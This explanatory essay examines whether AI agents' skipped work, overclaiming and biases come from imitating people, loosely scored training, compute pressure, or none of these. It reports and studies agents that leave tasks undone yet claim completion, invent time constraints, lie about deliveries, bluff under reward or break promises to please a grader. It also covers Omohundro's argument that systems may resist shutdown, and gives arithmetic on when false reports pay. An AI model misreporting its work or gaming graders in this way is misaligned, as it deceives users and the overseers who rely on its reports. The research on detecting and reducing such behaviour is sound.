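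Two models showed the clearest effects when playing characters in the sports scenarios. When the stated probability was 50%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave an average of 66.5% for a football result its character badly wanted and 40% for one its character dreaded. DeepSeek V3's figures for quidditch were 62.5% and 33%. None of the four models showed wishful thinking about the urn, although people do show it in abstract games of chance. Basing the stated probability on 10,000 simulations instead of 100 made no difference, although more reliable information should leave less room for wishful thinking.

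This looks more like copying from text than a general effect of desire on belief. Sports fans write hopefully about their teams, but urns appear mostly in probability exercises, where the right answer is found by calculation.

In a second experiment, Yongsatianchot and Marsella tested ten models on the urn alone. They told the models to consider human biases and let the character's emotions guide them, and added that the character felt really hopeful. Three models now showed wishful thinking. Claude Opus 3, for example, averaged 65.7% for the outcome its character most wanted and 35.5% for the one it least wanted. But three models also raised their estimates when the character had nothing at stake, and their answers mentioned feeling optimistic. A desire can't have caused that, so the models seem to have been writing as a hopeful person would.

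### The Putin essays

The best-known evidence for a human-like failing in a model without an assigned persona concerns cognitive dissonance. According to the theory, people feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their beliefs, and may change the belief to fit the action. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) describes how psychologists tested OpenAI's GPT-4o for this by having it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and checking whether its attitude to him changed. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, summarise the finding that GPT-4o's stated opinion moved towards the essay it had written, and moved further when the model had apparently chosen which essay to write.

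Their critics think the essay alone explains the change. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first experiment three times and added a condition in which the user supplied the essay. The model's opinion still followed the essay. Lehr and colleagues reply that they never claimed the model was sentient, and that they have answered the objection with new data.

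Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on choice, so their result does not challenge the second finding. Text prediction could explain that finding too. Someone who volunteers to praise Putin probably likes him more than someone ordered to do so. A model predicting what the essay's author would say next should therefore give a more favourable opinion after an apparent choice. The model would need to have learned how people's choices relate to their opinions, but it would not need to have any inner conflict.

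It is less clear that people themselves behave this way. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a 1983 experiment in which students wrote essays in favour of banning alcohol on campus. Those who wrote voluntarily changed their attitudes more than those who felt forced. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues later repeated the experiment across many laboratories, in the largest attempt of its kind, and failed to reproduce the effect. *When replication fails*, a commentary on the attempt, discusses whether the participants really felt they had a choice. GPT-4o may therefore have matched psychologists' descriptions of people more closely than people's actual behaviour.

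If a model's failings differ in detail from people's, that should count against the theory that it copied them, but the theory's defenders can explain many such differences away. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself and apologised. People rarely do this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent character and failed. They may be right, but if human-like behaviour supports the theory and other behaviour counts as failed imitation, very little could refute it.

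None of these experiments measured whether a model skips work. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They found that models report different levels of motivation for different kinds of task, that these reports go along with differences in behaviour, and that outside influences can change them. They see a resemblance to human psychology, which would fit with models copying people but doesn't show that a model does less of a task because people do.

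### A program with nothing to copy

Feynman's own example, Eurisko, counts against copying as a general explanation. Eurisko had no human writing to learn from, yet it produced a rule that credited itself with other rules' discoveries. Language models could still copy this failing from people, because the same failing can have different causes in different systems.

Copying from people and later training may also work together. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which models trained to write insecure code then expressed a desire to harm people, which nobody had trained them to do. Wang and colleagues (2025) looked inside a version of GPT-4o that had changed in this way and found that the pattern of activity with the most control over the change also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. The new training had apparently strengthened a kind of character that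 the model had already learned from text. A grader that rewards shortcuts might likewise make the Assistant more like a person who cuts corners, even on tasks the grader never scored.

The wording of the request can prevent this spread. When researchers trained models on the same insecure code but changed the prompts to ask for it explicitly, the models did not become broadly harmful. Marks and colleagues explain that writing insecure code is a sign of malice if nobody asked for it, but of helpfulness if the user did.

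## The case that training rewards looking successful

Some researchers blame these failings on graders that can't tell finished work from work that only looks finished. If this is right, the failings should appear wherever scoring is loose, and better scoring should reduce them.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the fullest statement of this view in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026. He describes a tendency he calls *apparent-success-seeking*, in which a model acts to appear successful across many kinds of task, possibly at the expense of doing them well.

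### Greenblatt's experience with Claude

Greenblatt often ran two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, for long stretches without supervision. On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 fairly consistently left parts of the work undone and then reported that it had finished. It tended to skip the trickier parts, especially those a program couldn't easily check. In its reports, it listed everything it had done, sometimes with tick marks, and played down the gaps or didn't mention them.

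In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to make a program asynchronous, so that it could switch between jobs instead of waiting for each to finish, and to let users interrupt it at various points. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The model also added no way for users to interrupt the program, and it tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

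He saw the same thing when a model ran a script to set up some new computers. The script failed and printed errors, but the model reported that the job was done. When he asked later, it acknowledged the failure. Such answers suggest that the model had the information when it wrote its report, although the question might instead have prompted it to check its record again.

Greenblatt tried giving the model a checklist to complete before stopping and having a second model review the work. When the reviewer found something missing, the first model often cited time constraints that didn't exist or relabelled the missing part as future work. He then set up the software so that the model could stop only after stating that it had completed the task thoroughly, but the statement was sometimes false. Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete less often, but he saw much more cheating from it, which he thinks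 may be because he had started giving it tasks where cheating was more likely.

Greenblatt's account is one user's experience and can't show how common the behaviour is in ordinary use. He acknowledges that his tasks were unusually hard, that many had no simple check, and that some were at the edge of what the models could manage. He often couldn't tell whether a model had failed to try or failed to understand. He expects other models to behave similarly, but some people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less.

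### How a grader could teach this

Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during RL. Suppose a model has to run five experiments and write a report. In one attempt, it runs all five, the last goes wrong, and it reports the failure. In another, it runs only four and doesn't mention the fifth. A grader that reads only the reports may prefer the second because it looks tidier, and RL then makes the model more likely to leave out the fifth experiment. After many such tasks, the model may develop a general habit of skipping whatever might visibly fail.

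He explains the models' testing habits in a similar way. They seemed to avoid testing whether a whole program worked and tended to run narrow tests that were almost sure to pass. He guesses that failed tests had coincided with low scores in training.

*EnvOpt* (2026), a paper on improving the tasks used to train agents, reports an example of this kind of grading. In two runs, an agent tried to deliver an audio clip and the system rejected the delivery. One agent admitted the error, while the other claimed that the clip had already been delivered. Both later made the approved delivery and received full reward, because the grader checked the clip, the receipt and the final state but not what the agent had said along the way. Equal rewards do nothing to discourage lying. They don't by themselves encourage it either, but training could favour lying if it saved even a little effort.

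A false report can also score higher than a true one. Halstead and Westover consider a model that has ignored the user's instruction to reason by a particular method and has no time to start again. If the grader can't see the chain of thought, a false claim to have followed the method will score higher than an admission that the model didn't, all else being equal. But they note that if the answer is wrong, for instance, the model may lose fewer points by admitting that it hadn't checked every possibility.

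The same pressure can arise without retraining the model. In *GEPA-Curator* (2026), an optimiser tried to improve an agent by editing its instructions. One new instruction was to do something plausible and generic, instead of asking, when a task didn't specify what to act on. The agent later claimed to have copied a software project when it had only looked up the command for copying it. The evaluator accepted this because the agent had no terminal to run the command in. The success rate rose, although the agent still couldn't do the task.

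Greenblatt attributes the behaviour of the Claude models he used to a jumble of habits that scored well in training, combined with motivated reasoning. He does not think they were deliberately sabotaging his work or pursuing a coherent hostile goal. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, his colleague Alex Mallen similarly worries about models that try to perform well only in ways that someone can check.

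Greenblatt also thinks perfect scoring on today's training tasks might not solve the problem, because the structure of some tasks may reward apparent success. He says models barely seem to try on conceptual and writing tasks, and he suspects this related failing has a partly separate cause.

### Pressure to use less computing

Developers also train models to solve problems without using too much computing, "for obvious economic reasons", the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio told the journalist Beatrice Nolan (2026) in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*. He says this goal can conflict with what the user asked for. He describes reward hacking as a sort of laziness, in which models take "the path of least resistance" despite their instructions. He sees it as a side effect of misalignment, where a model's behaviour differs from what its designers or users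 intended. For example, a model told not to fabricate research results may do so anyway because it is easier, then cover it up.

Strictly speaking, fabricating results and skimping on work have different causes. A model that fabricates results exploits a gap in the grading, while one that does less because its developers penalised long answers is responding to a goal they chose, even if they misjudged how strongly to pursue it. A grader that caught every false claim would stop the fabrication but not the skimping.

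Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Nolan how one pressure might follow the other. Raters favoured long answers because they looked more thorough, so models learned to write at length. Long answers cost more, so developers then pushed for short ones. If developers push too hard, models do less than users asked.

Greenblatt makes a similar guess about Opus 4.5, which often finished just before it filled its context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. RL might have penalised length, or cut off any run that reached the limit and marked it as failed. Greenblatt, Bengio and Singhal offer no training data to support these explanations.

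Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* shows that models face pressure to reason and write less, at least in how the company configured its coding product. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce waiting times, then reversed the change in April after complaints. It also told the models to keep final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. This instruction and a limit on text between tool calls together reduced two models' scores on one evaluation by 3%, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days.

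These were product settings, so they aren't evidence of what training had taught the models, though a user can easily mistake a changed setting for a trained habit. Anthropic lists Opus 4.6 among the affected models but not Opus 4.5, so the changes can't explain what Greenblatt saw in Opus 4.5.

### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows when a false report pays. Suppose an agent's claim to have completed a task earns 10 points if the grader accepts it, and a false claim costs 5 points if the grader catches it. Honest partial work earns 4. Full work also earns 10, but the effort costs 3, leaving 7. Let q be the chance that the grader catches a false claim. The average score for partial work reported as complete is then:

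10 × (1 − q) − 5 × q = 10 − 15q

| What the agent does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Completes the work and says so | 7 |
| Does part of the work and says so | 4 |
| Does part of the work and claims to have completed it | 10 − 15q |

The false claim beats full work when 10 − 15q is more than 7, or when q is below 20%. If the agent can't complete the task, its best honest option earns only 4, so the false claim scores higher whenever q is below 40%. At a 30% chance of being caught, for example, a false claim averages 5.5 points, so the agent scores best by doing the work if it can and by lying if it can't.

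The 40% figure also applies to an agent that tries to complete the work and fails. It has already made the effort, so it can only choose between an honest report and a false one. Harder tasks need better checking because agents fail at them more often, but false claims about those tasks are often the hardest to catch.

Pressure to use less computation makes false claims more attractive. If a length penalty raises the deduction for full work from 3 to 5, full work nets 5, and a false claim does better if the chance of being caught is below 33%. If the deduction is more than 6, honest partial work does better than full work even under a perfect grader. The agent is then lazy without being deceptive, because it does less than the user asked and openly says so.

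Designers could also give honest partial work a higher score. Raising it from 4 to 6 would reduce the checking needed after a failure from 40% to about 27%. But if they raised it above 7, an agent would do better to stop partway through every task and admit it.

The example assumes that making a false claim takes no effort, that every false claim is equally easy to catch, and that the grader never rejects honest work by mistake. It also assumes that training settles on whatever scores best on average. The agent doesn't have to calculate anything, but RL can reward a false claim only after the agent makes one, so a model with a strong habit of honesty may never learn that lying is rewarded. The numbers are invented, and different ones would change the thresholds.

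Some real graders would fall well short of both thresholds. *Learning What to Change* (2026) examined agents that write study materials and update students' records. A judge that saw only the text passed 169 of 180 trials, but the records were right in only 92. The judge rejected only 11 trials, so it caught at most 11 of the 88 with faulty records, or 12.5%. Those faults weren't necessarily false claims, but a judge that caught false claims at that rate would make lying the best policy in the example.

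### What happens when the scoring changes

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, ran an experiment very close to this example. They asked small language models whether a short program was correct. Answering "buggy" earned r points if the model also gave an input that made the program fail, which a checker could confirm. Answering "correct" always earned b points, because the reward didn't check that answer. When the program was faulty, bluffing with "correct" therefore always earned points, while an honest attempt earned them only if the model found an input that made the program fail.

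Honest attempts earn p × r points on average, where p is the share that succeed and r is the reward for a confirmed bug. Training should preserve honesty when p × r is greater than b, the reward for a bluff. One model succeeded 73.5% of the time before RL, so by this rule a confirmed bug had to earn it at least 1.36 times as much as a bluff.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven set-ups, including logic puzzles and school mathematics. When honest attempts initially earned more reward on average than bluffs, no run ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. When they earned slightly less, the result depended on what the reward tracked. In one set of puzzles, honest attempts initially averaged 95% of the reward for a bluff. In all four runs with a real checker, honesty fell early but recovered, ending between 68% and 85%. Four other runs rewarded honest attempts at random,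 with the same starting average, and all four collapsed into bluffing. Unlike the random rewards, the checker rewarded the models for getting better at honest attempts.

A simple probe could still read the right answer from the internal activity of one model that had collapsed, so RL seems to have changed what that model reported more than what it could recognise. Rewarding honest attempts too much caused a different failure. When they received three times as much reward as a bluff on average, both of the models that checked programs called about half of the correct programs buggy. These models were small and chose between two verdicts, whereas a working agent can mislead in many more ways.

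Ordinary question answering has a similar problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. The paper proposes deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, where t is the confidence above which the model should answer. If t is 75%, a mistake loses 3 points, and guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

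*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) tested a related change. Models stated their confidence in each answer, and the reward penalized the gap between that confidence and whether the answer was correct. Rewarding only correctness often makes a model's stated confidence less reliable, but this reward made it more reliable and also improved accuracy.

The best evidence from a leading model comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which studied an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from an RL run without safety training. The researchers trained copies of each version on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and others learned the reverse. Each copy then faced coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

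The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, but 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early version's figures were 40% and 24%, so the effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during RL. This supports the claim that RL can teach a model to follow the grader over its developers, although later safety training might have changed the result. The late version's chain of thought often made the choice explicit, which makes the behavior more calculated than the jumble of habits Greenblatt describes.

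A comparison of two related DeepSeek models also supports training, rather than copying from human text, as the source of shortcuts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing AI, reports that DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in a benchmark 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, a version with further RL, did so 13.9% of the time. If both models had just copied this behaviour from human text, there would be little reason to expect such a gap. *EvalSafetyGap* calls the result suggestive because it comes from one family of models and one benchmark.

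Studies that only test finished models can't settle what causes overclaiming. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) found overclaiming in all twelve models tested, but didn't vary the models' training.

### If every grader has gaps

A defender of Feynman could accept all this evidence and still say the weaknesses are necessary. Researchers keep finding flaws in scoring, even in programming, where tests make checking relatively easy. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes six kinds of scoring fault in a single training system for coding agents. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 300 program changes that had passed their tests during RL. At least 87 (29%) were wrong, and the researchers couldn't determine whether another 116 were correct.

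Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn this objection into a mathematical proof. They assume that a task has several aspects of quality, that the grader scores only some of them, and that the agent has limited resources, which it allocates partly in response to scores. It follows that the agent will put too little effort into the unscored aspects. They call reward hacking a "structural inevitability" and expect it to worsen as agents gain tools, because graders would also have to check how the tools work together, and the number of pairs rises from 45 with ten tools to 4,950 with a hundred.

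The proof shows that some distortion must occur under these assumptions, but not how much. Suppose a task has two equally valuable parts, the grader scores only one, and the value of each part grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. In Wang and Huang's model, an agent guided half by the score and half by what the user values would put 80% of its effort into the scored part, and the user would lose about 5% of the achievable value. If the score had 90% of the influence, the agent would put 99% of its effort there, and the loss would be about 23%. Reducing the score's influence therefore helps even when the grader still misses part of the task.

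Wang and Huang also argue that a single overall score can't close the gaps, because it gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. But one number can depend on every part of the work, and if it always equalled the work's true value, an agent that maximised it would serve the user perfectly. In practice graders don't know the true value, so whether a score can close the gaps depends on what they can find out, which varies from task to task. Wang and Huang accept that a grader could cover everything in formal verification, where a program checks a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, but they consider such full coverage unrealistic for AI in general.

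A grader also doesn't have to check every claim to make honesty the better choice. In the worked example, an agent that couldn't finish would do better to admit it if the grader thoroughly checked a random sample of slightly more than 40% of claims. If the penalty for being caught rose from 5 to 50, checking slightly more than 10% would be enough.

Fixing the scoring has also stopped specific failures. In *Maco-RL* (2026), one agent received full reward even though the software had rejected 90 of its attempts to use tools. Two training steps later, such rejections affected all 256 runs in the batch. The developers then required evidence that actions had worked and deducted points for each malformed request, but training collapsed again. Next, they ended any run at its first malformed request and gave it no reward. Training stayed stable for the remaining 100 steps.

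Better checking doesn't catch flaws that the scoring rules leave out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied models trained with RL on written lists of criteria. The training raised their scores on the lists but made their answers worse overall. When a stronger model applied the criteria, the decline on medical questions shrank from 2.26 points to 0.95 on a seven-point scale. Some decline remained because the lists didn't cover qualities such as relevance and concision. A larger penalty can't fix this, since the grader never penalizes flaws the lists don't cover.

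The objection therefore establishes a narrower necessity than Feynman's. A system that learns from an imperfect score will tend to neglect what the score misses. How badly it does so depends on the grader and on how strongly the score shapes its behaviour. An equally intelligent system that learned from a better score could behave differently.

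## The case that capable systems outgrow these failings, or never had them

Some sceptics expect AI systems to lose the habits they learned from imperfect scores as they improve, because a system capable enough to notice that a habit gets in the way of its own goals has a reason to get rid of it. Others think there was never much to outgrow, because words like "lazy" and "self-serving" describe people and misrepresent what happens in a machine.

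### A system that repairs itself

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that capable systems will tend to improve their own judgement. He considers any system that has a goal and picks actions likely to achieve it. Such a system could also change its own software, and improving it would help with everything the system did afterwards. Flaws in its judgement would be an obvious thing to fix first. The paper is mainly a warning, and Omohundro also argues that even a chess-playing machine might resist attempts to switch it off.

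Omohundro takes his standard of good judgement from economics. A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number for its desirability, and by this standard a rational agent chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. The expected utility theorem shows that an agent whose choices fit no utility function can lose resources for nothing. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person could drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off by their own values.

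Markets and natural selection tend to remove such flaws, but only once competitors exploit them. A system that understood its own workings could look for all of its flaws in advance. Omohundro expects it to remove every flaw that doesn't take too many resources to fix.

He applies the same reasoning to counterfeit reward. Suppose a chess machine keeps a count of its wins in memory. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can raise the number without playing. If its goal is to win games, it will predict that tampering with the count would win no games, and reject the idea. It would even work to prevent tampering, because raising the count would take time away from chess.

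Omohundro uses Eurisko's self-crediting rule as an example of the weakness, along with drug addiction, forged money, and teachers who helped pupils cheat once their pay depended on test results. His description of the rule matches Lenat's account of H59, not Feynman's retelling. He doesn't suggest that Eurisko outgrew the problem. Eurisko could rewrite its own rules, but it had only the scores to guide it.

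As Omohundro says, the ability to modify itself is therefore not enough for a system. It must also understand itself and represent its true goal, not a signal that stands in for it. A chess machine that had evolved to maximise the count and then gained access to its own memory would correctly conclude that raising the count directly was best.

His argument is even less reassuring about systems avoiding work, because he expects advanced systems to do the minimum work their goals require. That is welcome if the system has the same goal as the user. But if its goal is to get a good score, the minimum work is whatever satisfies the grader, and a more capable system will be better at finding it.

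### Whether today's models fit the argument

The theorem shows that an agent with inconsistent choices can be exploited. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's paper, points out that this doesn't directly imply his conclusion that the agent will be driven to become consistent. The agent might never meet anyone who exploits the flaw. Perfect consistency could also take more calculation than it saves, as Omohundro accepts.

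Language models fit Omohundro's assumptions rather badly. Developers retrain them and judge the results largely by scores, so the models don't normally decide how they change. It is also unclear whether they have stable goals. In the experiment with copies of OpenAI's o3, whether a copy kept its promise depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. The copies arguably had a stable goal of pleasing the grader, but that resembles the goal of raising the count, which Omohundro's argument does not rule out.

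A self-correcting system also has to recognise its mistakes. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) gave eight models 20 probability problems with counterintuitive answers, both with and without instructions to reason step by step. They then repeated the problems with a wrong answer added as the user's opinion. Relative to the original result, accuracy fell by 11% when the user gave only a wrong number, by 7% when the user gave a faulty argument written by the researchers, and by 34% when the argument came from another model's mistaken answer. Judging a user's suggestion isn't quite the same as checking one's own work, but a model that can't find the flaw in another model's argument is unlikely to remove that flaw from its own reasoning.

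Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, ask how far models fall short of a goal even when training has given them the right one. In one test, a judge model compared each answer with a reference answer and scored a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.492, the bigger Qwen2.5-72B averaged 0.590, and a much larger model that stood in for an ideal reasoner averaged 0.713. Training on human preferences narrowed such gaps but did not close them.

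Qian and He call the shortfall irrational, but their measure can't separate poor pursuit of a goal from lack of ability. On mathematics problems, they assume that an ideal reasoner always finds the right answer, so every wrong answer counts as irrational, even when the model couldn't have solved the problem. Their results show that models have room to improve, which is consistent with Omohundro's argument.

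### Errors that grew and then vanished

The best early evidence that capability removes human-like errors came from Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*. They used puzzles in which an obvious wrong answer comes to mind first. For example, if a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, when was the cave half full? Many people divide by two and say 30 days, but the answer is 59. Psychologists use such puzzles to measure whether people check their first thought, so the answers give evidence about mental effort as well as accuracy.

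Hagendorff and colleagues wrote 150 new puzzles of this kind because models had probably seen the originals in training. They gave the puzzles to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, and to 455 people.

| | Correct | Obvious wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |
| People | 38% | 55% |

The smallest models mostly gave evasive or senseless answers. A model had to understand a puzzle before it could make the human-like error, so the error became more common as models improved. It then nearly disappeared with ChatGPT. The pattern was similar for 50 questions with a hidden false assumption, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark (it was Noah who took them). GPT-3-davinci-003 identified the false assumption 18% of the time, and ChatGPT-4 did so 88% of the time.

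The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their working, but this explains only part of the change. When Hagendorff and colleagues told ChatGPT-4 to give only the shortest possible answer, it still got 88% of the puzzles right. Size is also an unlikely explanation. OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by training davinci-003 further for conversation, and the two were probably about the same size, so something in the later training made the difference.

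That training may have included similar puzzles. When Hagendorff and colleagues showed davinci-003 two solved examples of one type of puzzle, its accuracy on that type rose from 2% to 92%. If ChatGPT improved in the same way, it may have learned to solve these puzzles but still tend to accept the intuitive answer on others. To find out, researchers needed problems that looked familiar but had different solutions.

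### What newer models get wrong

Avena and colleagues tried the classic tests on recent models and no longer found the errors that earlier studies had reported. But the models averaged only 59% on 20 counterintuitive problems the researchers wrote themselves, compared with 96% on 50 ordinary textbook exercises. The best model, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, scored 84% on the counterintuitive problems. Models solved most famous paradoxes almost perfectly, but their accuracy dropped by more than 20% on average when the researchers disguised the same problems.

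One variant reversed the answer to the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with no prize behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins two times in three. In the variant, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep. The contestant wants the valuable sheep, and only the contestant can tell it from the ordinary one. From the other two doors, the host opens one that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both do, and reveals the ordinary sheep.

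If the contestant's door hides the valuable sheep, the host had to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the host could have revealed either sheep and would reveal the ordinary one only half the time. The contestant's door is therefore twice as likely to hide the valuable sheep as the car, so the contestant should keep that door. Several models recommended switching, which is the answer to the famous version of the puzzle.

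Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, found the same thing with riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. The researchers changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", which leaves nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on 30 real riddles but 50.7% on the altered ones, where they often invented a trick. The 100 human participants did better on the altered riddles (80.5%) than on the real ones (50.5%). If a model could recite a riddle from memory, it was more likely to solve that riddle and less likely to solve the altered version.

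These models answered without extended reasoning, which may have made them look worse. Still, their mistakes don't look like human laziness, because inventing a trick takes more ingenuity than answering an altered riddle literally. The people tended to take questions literally, so they usually gave the literal answer.

Extra reasoning doesn't always help. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models 30 management decisions, each in a plain version and a version with an irrelevant feature that sways people. Of the six biases tested, only anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, clearly affected the models in the same direction as people. It shifted answers by an average of 16% of the scale, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale. Framing shifted them more, by 34% of the scale, but in the opposite direction. People tend to avoid risks when a choice is presented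 as a matter of gains and accept them when it is presented as a matter of losses, and the models did the reverse.

In Kraishan's tests, models that reasoned before answering were no less biased than similar models that didn't, and no model became reliably less biased as it reasoned for longer. But Avena and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning usually helped with their probability problems. Those problems had answers that a model could calculate, whereas Kraishan's asked for judgements. Kraishan also tested each bias with only five decisions, and most of the models used little reasoning or varied it only slightly.

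The kind of question also affects whether better models are more rational. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) compared older and newer models from 2023 and 2024. On questions about beliefs, such as how to update a probability, better models were more rational. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of ten correctly, while Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten. But on questions about preferences, better models more often violated expected utility in the ways people do. Claude 2 did so on one question out of six and Claude 3 Opus on four.

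That fits poorly with Omohundro's theorem about consistent preferences, although none of these models was rewriting itself. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings made the models' preferences more like the raters'. The trend may not have lasted, since framing effects in the newer models that Kraishan tested were the opposite of those seen in people.

The case that models outgrow errors is strongest for well-known puzzles with definite answers. Stronger models also handled some of the altered problems better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, lost the least accuracy on the altered riddles, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that lost the most. By December 2026 developers had released more capable models than any in these tests, and those may do better still. Other biases have persisted, reversed or grown, so progress on one is weak evidence of progress on the rest. All of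 these tests use short questions, so they can't show whether an agent will finish a long job.

### Whether the human words fit

A lazy person could do the work but would rather not, and a person who reasons in a self-serving way has interests to protect. A short answer or a wrong conclusion is not evidence of either, because a machine can produce such outputs for much more mundane reasons.

In Kraishan's experiment, GPT-5.1 was meant to have a reasoning limit of 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens (pieces of text), but the service that passed on his requests converted all three limits into the same effort setting. The model used about 117 tokens each time. Someone who didn't know about the conversion might well call it lazy. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, exceeded the lowest limit in 79% of its answers, because nothing enforced that limit.

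An agent that should check 200 files might stop after 120 because training penalised long runs, its context window filled up, or a faulty tool listed only 120 files. Calling the agent "lazy" suggests a single cause and perhaps a single remedy, such as a firmer instruction, which would not fix a faulty tool.

Feynman's own remarks support this objection. In *Richard Feynman's Lecture on Artificial Intelligence*, he says that we could build a fast machine by copying a cheetah, but that using wheels would be easier. Wheels also fail for different reasons than legs do. Likewise, if machines don't think as people do, a failure that looks human may have a cause not found in people.

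Evidence from puzzles supports the same conclusion. In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023), an earlier version of their study, Hagendorff and Fabi wrote that the models' answers mirrored the human preference for easy thoughts, although ease played no part in how the models produced them. They could often trace the mistake to a phrase. GPT-3 solved every puzzle of one type when they removed the words "more than", though this also made the puzzles simpler. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, another study of older models, found that most wrong answers were not the ones that human biases produce. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, attributes some biases to the order in which a model processes text, regardless of its training data.

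The term "self-serving" is also difficult to apply because it implies a self with interests. *The Selfish Machine* describes an argument by Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun that there is no reason for AI systems to develop human-like drives for dominance and selfishness, because these systems didn't evolve by natural selection. One reply draws on Omohundro, who argues that almost any goal would give a system reason to preserve itself and gain resources. Such a system could act selfishly without inheriting any human drive.

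### What a definition without intent leaves out

Researchers can avoid much of this dispute by defining the failings by behaviour. If an agent's record shows 120 files and the agent reports 200, it overclaimed, whatever was going on inside it. Kraishan defines bias the same way. The two versions of each decision contain the same relevant information, so any consistent difference between the answers counts as bias.

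Feynman seems to have taken a similar approach. He compared asking whether a machine will feel good or understand what it is doing with asking whether it can scratch the lice out of its hair. He wanted people to look at the results. When he later spoke of machines "avoiding labor", he was describing what Lenat's program did, and he didn't say that it disliked work.

But these definitions group together cases that call for different responses. Suppose two agents each open 120 files and report having opened 200. The first lost the start of its record when its context window filled up, and guessed. The second still had the whole record, but had learned in training that reports of complete work score well. A larger context window would help only the first agent. The second may also report honestly whenever it expects a check, so a test that it recognises as a test could miss the problem.

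Researchers can distinguish a plain error from a false report that serves a goal without deciding whether a machine has feelings. If they keep the task and the evidence the same but change what the agent stands to gain, plain errors should stay about as common, while false reports that serve a goal should become more or less common as the reward changes. By this standard, the o3 copies that broke their promises were not just making mistakes. To call an omission lazy, researchers need to check instead whether the system can do the work when it has enough time, room and working tools.

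### Where the four positions disagree

People disagree about whether, and why, capable agents skip work they could have done and then report it as finished. Those who trace the failings to limited computing power expect skipped work almost everywhere, but this doesn't explain the false reports. If models copy people, false reports should be common in situations where people write them. If the cause is how graders score the work, false reports should be most common where the work is hardest to check. Sceptics expect most cases to result from full context windows, changed settings or ordinary mistakes.

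The positions also disagree about whether the failings fade as systems become more capable. If Omohundro is right, they will, at least in systems that represent their true goals and can repair themselves. Feynman's word "necessary" implies that some version will always remain. If the copying theory is right, better text or a better-chosen character should help more than added capability. Those who blame training expect improvement only where graders get better at least as fast as models learn to satisfy them.

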